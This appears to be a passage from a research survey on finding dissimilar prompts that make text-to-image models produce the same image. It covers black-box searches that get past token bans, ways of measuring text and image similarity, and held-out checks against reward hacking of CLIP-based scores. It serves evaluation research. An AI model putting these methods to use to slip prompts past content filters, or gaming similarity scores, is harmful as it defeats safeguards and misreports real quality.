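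Screening the tokens with five images each, as for all other prompts, takes about 250,000 images, compared with 25,000 for a search that tries 5,000 prompts. Maus and colleagues considered the screening too demanding to run more widely and limited these experiments to 32 categories.

But a searcher with many targets can avoid much of this work. The images for a token don't depend on the target, and the classifier gives probabilities for all 1,000 categories at once, so a searcher who saves those probabilities has to screen each text-to-image model only once. With CLIP embeddings of the same images, the searcher could also build a ban for any target picture without generating more images.

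### Results with four tokens

Each search could try up to 5,000 prompts and stopped early after 1,000 without progress. It succeeded if the classifier ranked the target first for at least three of five images. The broader categories combine several ordinary ones, any of which counts as a match. "Wolf", for example, includes the timber wolf, white wolf, red wolf and coyote.

| Task | Categories | TuRBO | Square Attack |
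|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens allowed | 400 ordinary | 18.5% | 1.5% |
| All tokens allowed | 150 broader | 42.0% | 12.7% |
| Token ban | 12 ordinary | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| Token ban | 20 broader | 60.0% | 0% |
| Token ban, placed before another prompt | ordinary | 25.0% | 0% |
| Token ban, placed before another prompt | broader | 37.3% | 0% |

The ban made the task harder, even though it appears to have made it easier. Maus and colleagues picked the 12 and 20 categories from those that the search had already solved with all tokens allowed, so the success rate on these categories started at 100%. The ban reduced TuRBO's success rate to about 60%. If every category that failed without the ban also failed with it, TuRBO's success rate with the ban would be about 11% over all 400 ordinary categories and 25% over the 150 broader ones.

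The samples are also small. TuRBO succeeded for 7 of the 12 ordinary categories, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 81%. The 0% reported for Square Attack on the broader categories may be a mistake, because the same table reports that 10% of its prompts met both this criterion and another, which is impossible if none met this one. TuRBO is still far ahead if the correct figure is 10% or somewhat higher.

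The low rates with all tokens allowed show that the search is weak. Each of the 400 ordinary categories has a single-token name, so one word was enough for a good prompt. Yet TuRBO found a prompt with a lower loss than both the name alone and "a picture of a" followed by the name for only 36.8% of the categories.

With the ban, TuRBO's prompt beat both plain prompts and passed the main test for 6 of the 12 categories and 11 of the 20. The odd prompts aren't necessarily better than plain English, because the search tuned them to this particular classifier. Zhu and colleagues deliberately searched for prompts whose images a classifier misclassifies, and a search that relies on one classifier could find such images by accident. A second classifier or a few human judges would catch most of these cases.

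The successful prompts don't read like descriptions of the images. For example, "Louisiana argonhilton deta" produced lizards. In the hardest task, the search put four tokens before an ordinary prompt about a different subject and could try up to 10,000 prompts. One result, "Pegasus yorkshire wwii taken a picture of the ocean", produced aircraft.

As a control, Maus and colleagues generated images from each token of several successful prompts separately. The classifier didn't identify the target in any of them, so in these examples the target appears only when tokens are combined. They show this for selected examples and give no overall rate. The result is unsurprising, since the ban had already removed every token that produces the target by itself. Testing pairs and triples would be more informative, because it would show whether two or three of the tokens are enough to produce the target.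 Four tokens form six pairs and four triples, so this would take only 50 images per prompt.

### Why unguided searches end in gibberish

"Louisiana argonhilton deta" would stand out in any list of real prompts. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Guided Decoding*, give a reason why prompt inversion tends to produce such text. An inversion method looks for the text T that makes the image I most probable. By Bayes' theorem,

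P(I | T) = P(I) × P(T | I) / P(T)

Here P(T | I) is the probability that someone who sees the image would write the text, and P(T) is the probability of the text in general. P(I) is the same for every text, so the search maximises P(T | I) / P(T). Dividing by P(T) favours rare text.

For example, suppose an ordinary caption has a probability of 0.01 given the image and 0.001 in general, a ratio of 10. A strange phrase with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.000001 has a ratio of 100, so the search picks it even though it is 100 times less likely given the image. The same probably applies to the four-token prompts, since their loss doesn't reward readable text either.

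Kim and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the image term by the probability that a language model gives to the text. Their program builds a prompt one token at a time. At each step it has ten unfinished prompts, extends each with its ten most likely next tokens under the language model, and keeps the ten best of the resulting 100. It estimates P(I | T) from the CLIP similarity between the text and the target image, so the search makes no queries to the image generator.

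In a test on AI-generated paintings, prompts found using both the CLIP term and the language model produced images with a CLIP similarity of 0.735 to the target. Using the CLIP term alone raised the similarity to 0.768 but made the prompts less coherent. Using the language model alone, which ignores the target, lowered the similarity to 0.487.

The shortcut depends on using the same CLIP model as the image generator. When the search used two CLIP models other than the one in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the similarity fell to 0.655 and 0.626. A searcher who doesn't know which encoder a commercial model uses can't count on the higher similarity, and many newer models don't use CLIP as their main text encoder. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) criticizes gradient-free inversion more broadly because its prompts, though easy to read, often produce images that differ substantially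 from the target.

### Letting a model write the changes

PromptEvolver, an evolutionary search by Buchnick and colleagues, generates images with FLUX.2-klein and uses a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to write the prompts. It starts with ten prompts of about 50 words each, which emphasise different aspects of the target image. For crossover, Qwen3-VL keeps the details that two parent prompts share, checks the differing details against the target image, and writes a child prompt with the more accurate version of each. In one case out of ten, it also compares the child with the target and makes one to three corrections.

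Only about five of the 50 children in a run mutate, so the search relies almost entirely on crossover. Raising the mutation rate from 10% to 50% increased average CLIP similarity on Microsoft COCO photographs only from 0.829 to 0.834.

On COCO, evolution reached a CLIP similarity of 0.83, while asking Qwen3-VL once for 60 prompts reached 0.79. But the evolutionary search had used CLIP to select its prompts. On DreamSim, a separate measure designed to match human judgments, the evolved prompts scored 0.75 and the single request scored 0.76.

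The human judges' narrow preference for the evolved prompts was strongest for images from Lexica, a collection of AI-generated art, where 62.9% chose them. Only 43.8% chose them for celebrity portraits. Buchnick and colleagues suspect that one good description is already enough for a portrait. Evolution helps, but most of the quality comes from the vision-language model's initial description of the image.

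*Automated Black-Box Prompt Engineering for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (He, Robey and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, which uses feedback to revise prompts. One vision-language model writes a prompt, the text-to-image model generates a single image, and another vision-language model scores its similarity to the target from 0 to 10. The first model then receives the image and score, generates an explanation of what to improve, and writes a new prompt. To reproduce a given picture, PRISM uses six separate runs of five rounds each, then scores the five best prompts twice more to reduce the effect of chance.

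Here too, the repeated rounds add little. GPT-4V wrote the prompts, and a single prompt gave a CLIP similarity of 0.756. Picking the best of 30 independent prompts with the same re-scoring raised this to 0.771, and six conversations of five rounds each reached 0.776. The prompts are fluent, with a perplexity of about 16 under the language model Mistral 7B, compared with about 840 for PEZ, an older method that uses gradients from CLIP.

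### Adding a text distance

None of these three methods includes a term for text dissimilarity, so they tend to produce good descriptions of the target image. In one PromptEvolver run on a photograph of a lorry, evolution added the company's full name and the number plate to the prompt. Standard tests of prompt inversion also encourage good descriptions, and a collision would score badly on them. According to *PROVE*, published evaluations measure text similarity as well as image similarity, and Kim and colleagues count closeness to human captions as a sign of quality.

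A text distance is easy to compute, but adding it to the fitness would probably not be enough. None of the three groups tried this, so we can only reason about what such a search would need.

A collision search would have to change the instructions that PromptEvolver gives Qwen3-VL, the model that writes its prompts. PromptEvolver instructs Qwen3-VL to resolve every conflict between two parent prompts in favour of the more accurate description, which moves the child prompts towards the target prompt whatever the fitness function rewards. A collision search could give Qwen3-VL only earlier prompts and their scores, without the target image.

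The program would need to measure distance between whole prompts, with an embedding model that recognises paraphrases. A list of forbidden words would not be enough, because a language model barred from writing "clock" or "tower" can still describe a clock tower as "a timepiece high on a stone spire".

The program could also check the distance before it generates any images. Writing a prompt usually takes much less computation than generating several images from it, so the writer could propose 100 candidates per generation and the program could draw images only for those that pass. An early check does less harm here than in the search by Liu and colleagues, because the writer can replace half a sentence in one step.

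Finally, a search that rewards difference needs a limit on how far it can go. In *Evolve to Inspire*, Inch, Chaiyapattanaporn and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite prompts and kept the ones whose images differed most from those already found. Each rewrite followed a randomly chosen instruction, such as changing the lighting or the composition. These instructions raised the effective number of different images in a set from 2.6 to 3.6. But about 1 in 100 images lost the original subject, and Inch and colleagues suggest a penalty to prevent this.

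A collision search has the opposite aim, to change the text while keeping the image the same, but it could drift in the same way. A one-sided penalty would reduce that risk. The language model may matter too. In longer runs, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the more capable o3 raised the effective number of images from 4.2 to 5.2, so current models might find indirect wordings that 2024 models would have missed.

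### Comparing the costs

At the DALL·E 3 price of 12 cents per image, the 180 images of a PromptEvolver run would cost about $22, and the first 30 images of a PRISM run would cost $3.60. The genetic search by Liu and colleagues cost between $96 and $625. A full four-token search would cost $3,000, and screening the vocabulary would cost another $30,000. These costs explain why Maus and colleagues ran their experiments on models they could download.

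The image counts do not include calls to language models. PromptEvolver called its vision-language model about 56 times per target and took a little over six minutes. PRISM needs at least 60 calls, half of them for scoring.

The methods that need less computation also solve an easier problem, because they are allowed to look at the target and describe it, while the two that need more have to avoid the obvious words. A collision search with a language model would probably fall somewhere between these two groups, but it is hard to say where without an experiment.

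| Method | What it searches | Distance rule | Readability | Images per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (genetic search) | Words and spellings | Minimum text distance from the target prompt | Mostly readable, with misspellings and odd words | About 800, or 5,200 with word importance (ten later rounds) |
| Maus and colleagues (TuRBO or Square Attack) | Vectors for four tokens | Ban on tokens that produce the target alone | Unconnected words and fragments | Up to 25,000, plus about 250,000 once per model for the ban |
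| Kim and colleagues (visually guided decoding) | Tokens proposed by a language model | None | Mostly fluent | None during the search |
| He and colleagues (PRISM) | Prompts written by a vision-language model | None | Fluent | 30, or 40 if each re-scoring uses a new image |
| Buchnick and colleagues (PromptEvolver) | Prompts written by a vision-language model | None | Fluent, about 50 words | 180 |

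## How are "far apart" and "alike" measured?

The prompts that Liu and colleagues found are easier to recognise as descriptions of the target than their low similarity scores suggest, probably because the sentence encoder used to compute the scores handles misspellings much worse than people do. Whether two prompts count as a collision therefore depends heavily on how the researcher measures text and image similarity.

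### Distance between texts

The simplest measures compare the text of the prompts. Word overlap counts the words that two prompts share. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one prompt into the other. The table shows both measures for some invented prompts, each compared with the target prompt "a white boat on a lake".

| Prompt | Words shared with the target (of 6) | Edit distance | What a reader would picture |
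|---|---|---|---|
| a whtie baot on a lkae | 3 | 6 | The target |
| a pale dinghy on a tarn | 3 | 13 | Nearly the same scene (a tarn is a small mountain lake) |
| a white goat on a lake | 5 | 1 | A goat |
| a brown cow on the grass | 2 | 15 | An unrelated scene |

Word overlap and edit distance both put the goat prompt closest to the target, although it changes the subject of the picture. By word overlap, the misspelled prompt and the paraphrase are equally far from the target, because each shares only "a", "on" and "a" with it. A search that requires a minimum word distance could therefore succeed just by misspelling every noun. Edit distance does better on the misspelling, but it puts the paraphrase almost as far from the target as the cow prompt is.

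A banned-word list has the same weaknesses. A ban on "boat" doesn't stop "baot" or "dinghy". The token ban by Maus and colleagues catches more but misses combinations of tokens.

Sentence embeddings handle paraphrases much better, and should place the dinghy close to the boat and the goat further away. Misspellings are harder, because a sentence encoder splits "baot" into unfamiliar pieces and may lose a meaning that a reader would easily recover. A simple remedy is to correct the spelling of both prompts and report the distance before and after correction.

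BERTScore, another common measure, pairs each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. A score that seems high can still be a relatively poor result. *EDITOR* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts from six inversion methods with the original captions of images from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. All six methods scored between 0.78 and 0.83, even though some produce fluent sentences and others produce gibberish.

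Human judgement matters most, since a collision is supposed to be a prompt that people wouldn't connect with the image. But asking people how different two sentences are is vague, and they may judge by the wording. A better test would show readers only the found prompt and ask which of ten pictures it will produce. If they choose the target picture much more than 10% of the time, as they surely would for "A hoesse is standing on gra ss", the prompt still describes it.

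### When the text distance uses the generator's own encoder

Liu and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to decide whether a prompt was far enough from the target. This measurement is circular when combined with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which also uses a CLIP text encoder to guide its images.

If the program measures text distance with the same encoder that feeds the generator, it will miss some of the best collisions. When the encoder maps two very different sentences to almost identical vectors, the generator produces almost the same image for both, which is an ideal collision. But the measured text distance is close to zero, so the program rejects the pair. The search can find only collisions where the encoder separates the texts and the generator still produces similar images.

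The encoder may also make the opposite error and place a misspelling far from the correct word. The text distance is then too large, and a search that requires a large distance will favour text the encoder handles badly.

The overlap is only partial, because CLIP's text distance compares one vector per prompt while Stable Diffusion receives one vector per token. Still, using an unrelated sentence encoder avoids most of the problem and adds little computation. Liu and colleagues used one, the Universal Sentence Encoder, for their final results, but not during the search.

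Image scores can be circular too. DALL·E 2 generates pictures from CLIP embeddings (*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, 2022), so a CLIP score for its pictures is partly based on the representation that produced them. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) notes that CLIP scores favour Stable Diffusion for a similar reason, and that Stable Diffusion's images can match a caption better than the real photographs do.

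Earlier models had the same problem. According to *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), many groups trained their models with the same encoders that later scored them, and reported scores much higher than those of real images. With an independently trained encoder, real images scored 69.4%, and the earlier models tested in the paper scored between 49.8% and 59.1%. The independent scores also agreed better with human judges.

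### Perplexity measures naturalness

Some papers report perplexity alongside text distance, and the two are easy to confuse. A language model gives each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a text whose tokens each have a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50.

The calculation uses only one text, so it can't measure the distance between two. For example, "a brown cow on the grass" is ordinary English but far from the boat prompt, while "a whtie baot on a lkae" is very improbable English but has the same meaning as the boat prompt.

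Published results show the same separation between closeness in meaning and naturalness. In the LAION test by Li and colleagues, the prompts from PH2P, a gradient method, and from PRISM had nearly equal BERTScores, 0.802 and 0.803, but very different perplexities, 9,622 and 173. Among the prompts that Liu and colleagues tested on DALL·E mini, the least natural were also the closest in meaning to the target prompts. These were hand-made prompts that join pieces of related words, and they had the highest perplexity, 6,815, and the highest similarity to the targets, 0.46.

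Perplexity is still worth reporting because it indicates whether a prompt would stand out in a list of ordinary ones. Its value depends on the language model used to compute it, so a figure from GPT-2 isn't comparable with one from Mistral 7B.

### Same object, same scene or same picture

Two images can be alike because they show the same kind of object, show the same scene, or are nearly identical. The common measures of image similarity differ mainly in which of these they detect.

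| Measure | What a high score means | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier label | Same object | The rest of the scene |
| Retrieval precision | A scene that fits the target caption | Anything the caption leaves out |
| CLIP or BLIP similarity | Similar subject and style | Positions and small details |
| DreamSim | Similar main objects, colours and layout | Differences in the background |
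| LPIPS | Similar local patterns in the same places | The same scene from another angle |
| Copy detection | Same picture, perhaps cropped or recoloured | A newly drawn version of the same scene |
| Human raters | Depends on the question | Depends on the question |

Classifier labels are the coarsest measure of image similarity, because a boat in a harbour and a boat in a storm both count as boats. *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2019) shows images of different objects and scenes that one classifier put in the same category.

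CLIP similarity captures much more, but two images with a very high similarity can still differ in detail. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) describes pairs of images that differ in one detail that changes the answer to a question. The pairs have an average CLIP similarity of 0.95, yet people reliably see the difference.

BLIP, like CLIP, was trained on captioned images, and Buchnick and colleagues note that both handle spatial relations poorly. In one of their examples, the target shows a dog swimming near a waterfall, but a prompt written without evolution produced a dog facing away from it. When they also told their program to describe where objects are, the images seemed to match the targets better, but the scores hardly changed. They suspect that the CLIP and BLIP scores failed to reflect a real improvement.

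DreamSim comes closer to human perception. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) showed people a reference image with two variations and asked which variation was more similar to it. They kept about 20,000 sets of three images on which people agreed, and used them to tune a combination of CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINO, a model that learned from images without captions. The tuned model matches human choices 96% of the time on sets where people agreed, compared with 50% for guessing. Its score depends mostly on foreground objects and meaning, but also on colour and layout.

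DreamSim contains CLIP, so it is a weak check on a search that optimises CLIP similarity. *What Comes Next?* (2026) compared the two measures on 32 set-ups for generating the next picture in an illustrated story. The correlation between DreamSim distance and CLIP similarity was −0.98, where −1 would be perfect agreement because distance falls as similarity rises. Adding DreamSim to CLIP would therefore provide very little extra information for comparing whole methods. The scores are averages over many images, however, and the two measures may disagree more often about a single pair.

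LPIPS compares images patch by patch. *CLPIPS* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.43 between LPIPS and people's similarity rankings, which rose to 0.52 after LPIPS was tuned on such rankings. LPIPS can still add information that CLIP similarity alone would miss. On DiffusionDB, a collection of AI-generated images, Li and colleagues found that PRISM beat their own method on CLIP similarity (0.822 to 0.807) but did worse on LPIPS distance (0.403 to 0.385, where lower is better).

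Copy detection is much stricter than the other measures. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, count two images as copies only if they come from the same source image. Their model, SSCD, learns to match an image with its blurred, rotated or cropped versions, and with versions that have text added. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, reports that SSCD finds mirrored and recoloured duplicates but also falsely matches images built on the same template. Two images of a boat generated from different seeds would usually fail this test, so it is too strict for most collision searches. It is useful for checking claims that two prompts produce the same picture, not just the same scene.

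### Ranking the right caption first

Liu and colleagues measured success with retrieval precision, which scores likeness by how often the right caption ranks near the top among wrong ones. With 99 wrong captions, a random ranking would put the right one first 1% of the time and in the top three 3% of the time.

*Object-driven Text-to-Image Synthesis via Adversarial Training* (2019) points out that the test captures only what the ranking model captures. *Semantic Object Accuracy* also notes that a caption about snow can rank very high for an image with nothing but a white background.

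It also depends on the number of wrong captions. *Realistic Image Generation using Region-phrase Attention* (2019) reports that precision falls as more are added, so it also gives results with 29,999 wrong captions. If the target caption fits an image better than 99.9% of other captions do, it will rank first among 100 captions about 91% of the time, since 0.999⁹⁹ is 0.91. Among 30,000, about 30 captions will rank above it.

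When testing for a collision, the kind of wrong captions used probably matters more than how many there are. *Unifying Multimodal Transformer for Bi-directional Image and Text Generation* (2021) uses a harder test that replaces one word of the caption with another from the same category. An image for "a white boat on a lake" would have to fit that caption better than "a white canoe on a lake". A few captions like this would be more useful in a search for collisions than hundreds about unrelated subjects such as pizzas and surfers.

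### People and models as judges

In *PROMPTMINER* (2025), human raters saw a target image and seven images from different inversion methods in random order, and scored each one's similarity to the target from 0 (not similar at all) to 5 (almost identical). They didn't know which method or prompt had produced each image. Hiding the prompt is especially important for collisions, because a rater who has just read "cassavas" may look for one in the picture.

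Vision-language models are a much cheaper alternative, but they may have trouble recognising when two images are equally good. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and models which of two images showed a value more strongly. Most people answered "about the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs, while most models did so for only 5. The models agreed with each other 74% of the time and people only 54%, so agreement among judges doesn't prove that they are right. Values are harder to judge than boats, but a tendency to see differences would also affect judgments of likeness.

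Models do better on simpler questions. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), the correlation between a model's ratings and human ratings ranged from 0.57 for the coherence of the content to 0.70 for relevance to the prompt, about as high as the correlation between two people's ratings. The model was too lenient on visual defects such as unreadable text. It therefore seems reasonable to let a model judge whether an image shows a boat on a lake, but to have people judge whether two images are the same picture.

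The judge should also have no connection with the generator. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) reports ratings from Claude Opus 5 because Claude's developer made none of the eight image generators tested.

### Why a search needs a held-out measure

A search keeps the prompts with the highest scores, whether those scores reflect real likeness or error. If a search tries 800 equally good prompts and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score will be about 0.10 above its true value. Generating and scoring new images for the winning prompt removes the part of this error that comes from lucky seeds, but not systematic errors, such as a texture that CLIP always misclassifies as water.

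*GLIDE* (2021) compares two ways of steering an image generator towards a prompt, CLIP guidance and classifier-free guidance. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more, but people judged that classifier-free guidance matched the prompts better. Its Elo score was 110.9 against 29.3, which corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. The paper suggests that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model that computed the score.

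A search can exploit CLIP's errors without gradients. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) used a black-box evolutionary search to find images that CLIP matches with captions they don't show. The search varied the compressed representation of an image, which gave it a lot of freedom. A prompt search has less freedom because every candidate image has to come from the text-to-image model, and these images usually look natural. The errors it can exploit are therefore probably smaller.

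They don't disappear, however. When Buchnick and colleagues optimised BLIP similarity instead of CLIP similarity on COCO photographs, the BLIP score rose from 0.85 to 0.89 and the CLIP score stayed at 0.79. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more serious version, in which image models trained to raise an object detector's score did so while their scores for human preference and visual quality got worse.

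A search can exploit flaws in the score it optimises, so its results need to be checked with a held-out measure, one the search didn't use. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) treats gains that appear only on the optimised score as a sign of reward hacking, and adds a human comparison because automatic scores can't show whether the gains are real.

The held-out measure should differ substantially from the one used in the search. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) adjusted images until their embeddings matched those of 100 photographs. Each model generally gave its highest scores to the images adjusted to match its own embeddings, but the images made with ordinary CLIP looked like pure noise to people. DINO's scores distinguished these noisy images from better reconstructions. DINO is therefore a sensible check on a search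 that uses CLIP, and more independent than DreamSim or another version of CLIP.

### Testing CLIP as a substitute for the generator

Some search methods, such as the one by Kim and colleagues, save money by using CLIP to compare candidate texts with the target image instead of generating images. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) tested whether text chosen with CLIP makes the text-to-image model generate the target image.

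Williams and colleagues took 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion and generated ten images from each with version 2.1. They then used seven methods to try to recover a prompt from each image. Five searched for tokens with a high CLIP similarity to the image. The other two were PRISM and BLIP-2, a captioning model that describes the picture. They generated two images from each recovered prompt and compared these images with ones from the original prompts.

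This comparison used FID and KID, which measure how much two sets of images differ in the features that an image-recognition network extracts. Lower scores mean the sets are more alike. The table gives the published averages for the three best methods, along with text similarity as measured by a separate sentence encoder.

| Source of the prompts | KID | FID | Text similarity to the original prompt |
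|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | −0.001 | 209.8 | – |
| PRISM | 0.039 | 262.0 | 0.440 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.049 | 270.1 | 0.397 |
| PEZ (uses gradients from CLIP) | 0.048 | 280.4 | 0.346 |

All five token searches found prompts with a higher CLIP similarity to the image than the original prompt had. But PRISM's prompts produced the closest images, and the captioning model did about as well as PEZ, the best of the token searches. This suggests that CLIP is not a good substitute for the generator.

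Gradients seem to have helped little in some of these searches. Random search, which replaces one token at a time and keeps the best result, did about as well as GCG, which uses gradients to choose the replacements. Both found prompts nearly as good as their best within about 25 of 3,000 steps.

The first row of the table provides a baseline for interpreting the others. Even new images from the original prompts had an FID of 209.8, so PRISM's 262.0 is much better than it looks compared with an ideal of zero.

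The study is evidence against searches that never query the generator. It doesn't discredit the fitness function that Liu and colleagues used, which compares the target with an image the model has generated. Williams and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for newer models.

In a later comparison using images from Flickr, Li and colleagues found a CLIP similarity between target and generated image of 0.722 for PEZ, 0.691 for BLIP-2 and 0.742 for Janus-Pro, a newer vision-language model. PEZ scored higher than BLIP-2, the captioning model that had matched it in the earlier study, but lower than Janus-Pro. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) found that CLIP could pick out the right prompt summary for more than 86% of generated images, but questions whether its score can rank several images of the same prompt. A prompt search depends on that kind of ranking, especially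 near the end, when most candidates already produce images of roughly the right thing.

### A worked evaluation

All the numbers in this example are invented. A search has found a prompt whose images have an average CLIP similarity of 0.79 to the target image, using seeds that played no part in the search. To interpret this, the researcher needs two baselines:

1. Images from the target prompt, generated with other seeds, have an average similarity of 0.88 to the target image.
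2. Images from unrelated prompts have an average similarity of 0.52 to it.

The found prompt has closed (0.79 − 0.52) / (0.88 − 0.52), or 75%, of the gap. If unrelated images had scored 0.70 instead of 0.52, the same score of 0.79 would have closed only 50%. The upper baseline also depends on the target and the model. If the target is a photograph, even the target prompt may produce images that score well below 0.88. A model that produces almost the same image with every seed will have a higher upper baseline than one with more variety.

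The researcher repeats the calculation with DINO, which the search didn't use. The target prompt scores 0.80, unrelated prompts 0.20 and the found prompt 0.50, so the found prompt closes 50% of the gap between unrelated prompts and the target. The two scales may not be directly comparable, but the drop from 75% with CLIP suggests that some of the apparent success is specific to that model.

The text distance needs baselines too. On average, paraphrases of the target prompt have a distance of 0.20 from it, and unrelated sentences have a distance of 0.80. The found prompt's distance is 0.65, which is 75% of the way from a paraphrase to an unrelated sentence. Correcting its spelling reduces the distance to 0.35, or 25% of the way, so misspellings accounted for most of its distance beyond that of a paraphrase.

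Another baseline comes from *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, which measures how often an object appears by chance by replacing its name in the prompt with a blank and generating the images again. The same could be done for "a cassavas that is on the side of a towe r". If the model often draws a clock when "cassavas" is blank, the clock comes from the rest of the prompt rather than the odd word.

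Finally, the researcher repeats the search for ten targets and succeeds every time. The true success rate could still be well below 100%. If it were 69%, ten successes in a row would happen about 2.5% of the time, the usual cut-off for a 95% confidence interval, so the interval runs from 69% to 100%. For nine successes in ten, it runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the two results are hard to tell apart.

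The larger run on DALL·E mini by Liu and colleagues succeeded in 45 of 50 trials, which gives a much narrower interval of 78% to 97%. PromptEvolver's images won 521 of 956 votes, which gives an interval of 51% to 58%, although the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because 94 people cast all the votes. These intervals account only for chance variation, and a lenient test will produce a high success rate however many trials there are.

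### What a credible report should state

- The model and version, the number of targets attempted, and every found prompt, including the failures.
- The text distance before and after spelling correction, and whether its encoder is related to the generator's.
- The image score that the search optimised, and at least one held-out score from a different kind of model.
- The same scores for the target prompt with other seeds and for unrelated prompts.
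- The number of new images per prompt, from seeds that the search did not use.
- The exact question put to human judges, and whether they could see the prompts.
- Success counts with confidence intervals, and the success rate expected by chance.

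## Do the prompts still work with another seed or another model?

A high similarity score shows only that a prompt worked on one model with the seeds used to score it. Someone who reuses the prompt may use a different seed, a different model or a later version of the same product. A new seed changes only the random noise, while a different model may have a different text encoder and other training images. A later version may be the old model with extra training or a new model under the same name. A prompt can still work after one of these changes and fail after another, so each change needs its own test.

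### New seeds on the same model

Liu and colleagues submitted the same prompts ten times each to DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Imagen, then repeated their caption-ranking test. The target caption ranked in the top three every time, so the prompts did not depend on a particular seed. But this lenient test doesn't show how closely the ten images resembled the target image or each other, and they don't report how often the caption ranked first.

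The result is better than one would expect from the search method, because the fitness formula compares only one image per candidate with the target. Suppose a group of 50 candidates contains one good prompt, which produces the target in 90% of its images, and 49 poor ones, which produce it in 10%. If each prompt generates one image, an average of 4.9 poor prompts and 0.9 good ones will produce the target, so over many such groups only about 16% of the successes come from good prompts.

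If the program generates three images per candidate and requires all three to succeed, 94% of the successes come from good prompts. This takes 150 images instead of 50, and the good prompt fails 27% of the time. The program can apply the same rule with about 62 images if it generates one image per candidate, discards the failures, and generates two more for each of the roughly six candidates that remain. PRISM, the search by He and colleagues, similarly re-scores only its five best prompts.

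Averaging similarity scores over several images per prompt also helps, but the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of images. In the earlier example, the best of 800 equally good prompts scored about 0.10 too high. Averaging three images per prompt would reduce this error to about 0.06, and averaging four would reduce it to about 0.05.

Buchnick and colleagues score each prompt by averaging the scores of three images, but their program reuses that score in each generation the prompt survives. A prompt whose three images happened to score well can therefore stay in the group until the end. Generating new images for the ten survivors in every generation would add 150 images to the 180 that a run already needs, while retesting only the final ten would add 30. The program also returns the best of the winning prompt's images, so a reader who sees only that image may overestimate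 how good the next one will be.

Using the same seed for the target image and the candidates' images can also cause error, because some of their similarity may then come from the shared noise. Simonen and colleagues used a single seed for all 130 prompts in their manual study of Midjourney's default images. When they changed the seed, the same prompt produced a different default image. The two images shared some motifs, but people might not connect them.

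Unrelated prompts can produce similar images even without a shared seed. Simonen and colleagues also examined 757,728 Midjourney images, most of them made with random seeds. They found 4,715 clusters of similar images from dissimilar prompts, containing about 4.8% of all the images, but they didn't find the default images from their manual study. A searcher who generates the target image should still use a seed that no candidate will share. Liu and colleagues didn't have this problem because their targets were photographs.

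### Collapsed generation and memorised images

Some prompts produce almost the same image with every seed. In *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use such prompts to test whether an online service is running a copy of someone else's model. They generate four images per prompt, measure the similarity of each of the six pairs with the copy-detection model SSCD, and average the results. They call the generation collapsed if this average is far above that of ordinary prompts.

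Collapse is often a sign of memorisation, where the model reproduces an image from its training data. For their tests with text prompts, Huang and colleagues started with prompts already known to reproduce training images, 500 each for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. They kept the four per model with the most consistent results. These are extreme cases, so the experiment doesn't show how common collapse is.

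The pattern was specific to the model. Prompts that collapsed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave much more varied images on 2.1, and the reverse was also true. To rule out differences in design or training data, Huang and colleagues also trained four small image generators on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random seeds used in training. The inputs that collapsed on one generator gave varied images on the other three. (These inputs were labels for individual training images, not text.)

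A memorised image can easily be mistaken for a collision. Suppose a photograph of a white boat on a lake appears many times in the training data, always captioned with a shop's name. The shop's name might then produce the photograph with every seed. If the photograph is also the target image, the text distance is large, the image similarity is nearly perfect and changing the seed makes no difference.

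This would be a collision by the definition used so far, but a misleading one, because the model would be reproducing a picture it had learned with that caption. We would learn little about how it handles other prompts. The prompt may not look suspicious either. The collapsed prompts had an average perplexity of 42 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 51 for 2.1, much closer to PRISM's fluent prompts than to the gibberish from PEZ.

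A searcher can check for memorisation in several ways:

- Compare the found prompt's images with each other, and do the same for ordinary prompts on the same model.
- Try the prompt on a separately trained model, where a memorised image should usually disappear.
- Look for the image in the training data, if the data is public.

The model's owner can also look at the training loss, which measures the model's error on each training image. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, collapsed examples were about 12.5 times as likely as normal ones to have a loss below 0.02.

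Invented words can also give consistent images. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) tested 200 nonsense words built from suggestive English sounds, such as "cr-" and "-oid", on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each word was used to generate 16 images, and the test was how often an image's nearest neighbour, among all 5,664 images in the experiment, came from the same word. The average was 37%, compared with 21% for random pronounceable words and 14% for strings of consonants. Chance would give about 0.3%, so even meaningless strings have some consistent effect on the image, but most of these words would be unreliable prompts.

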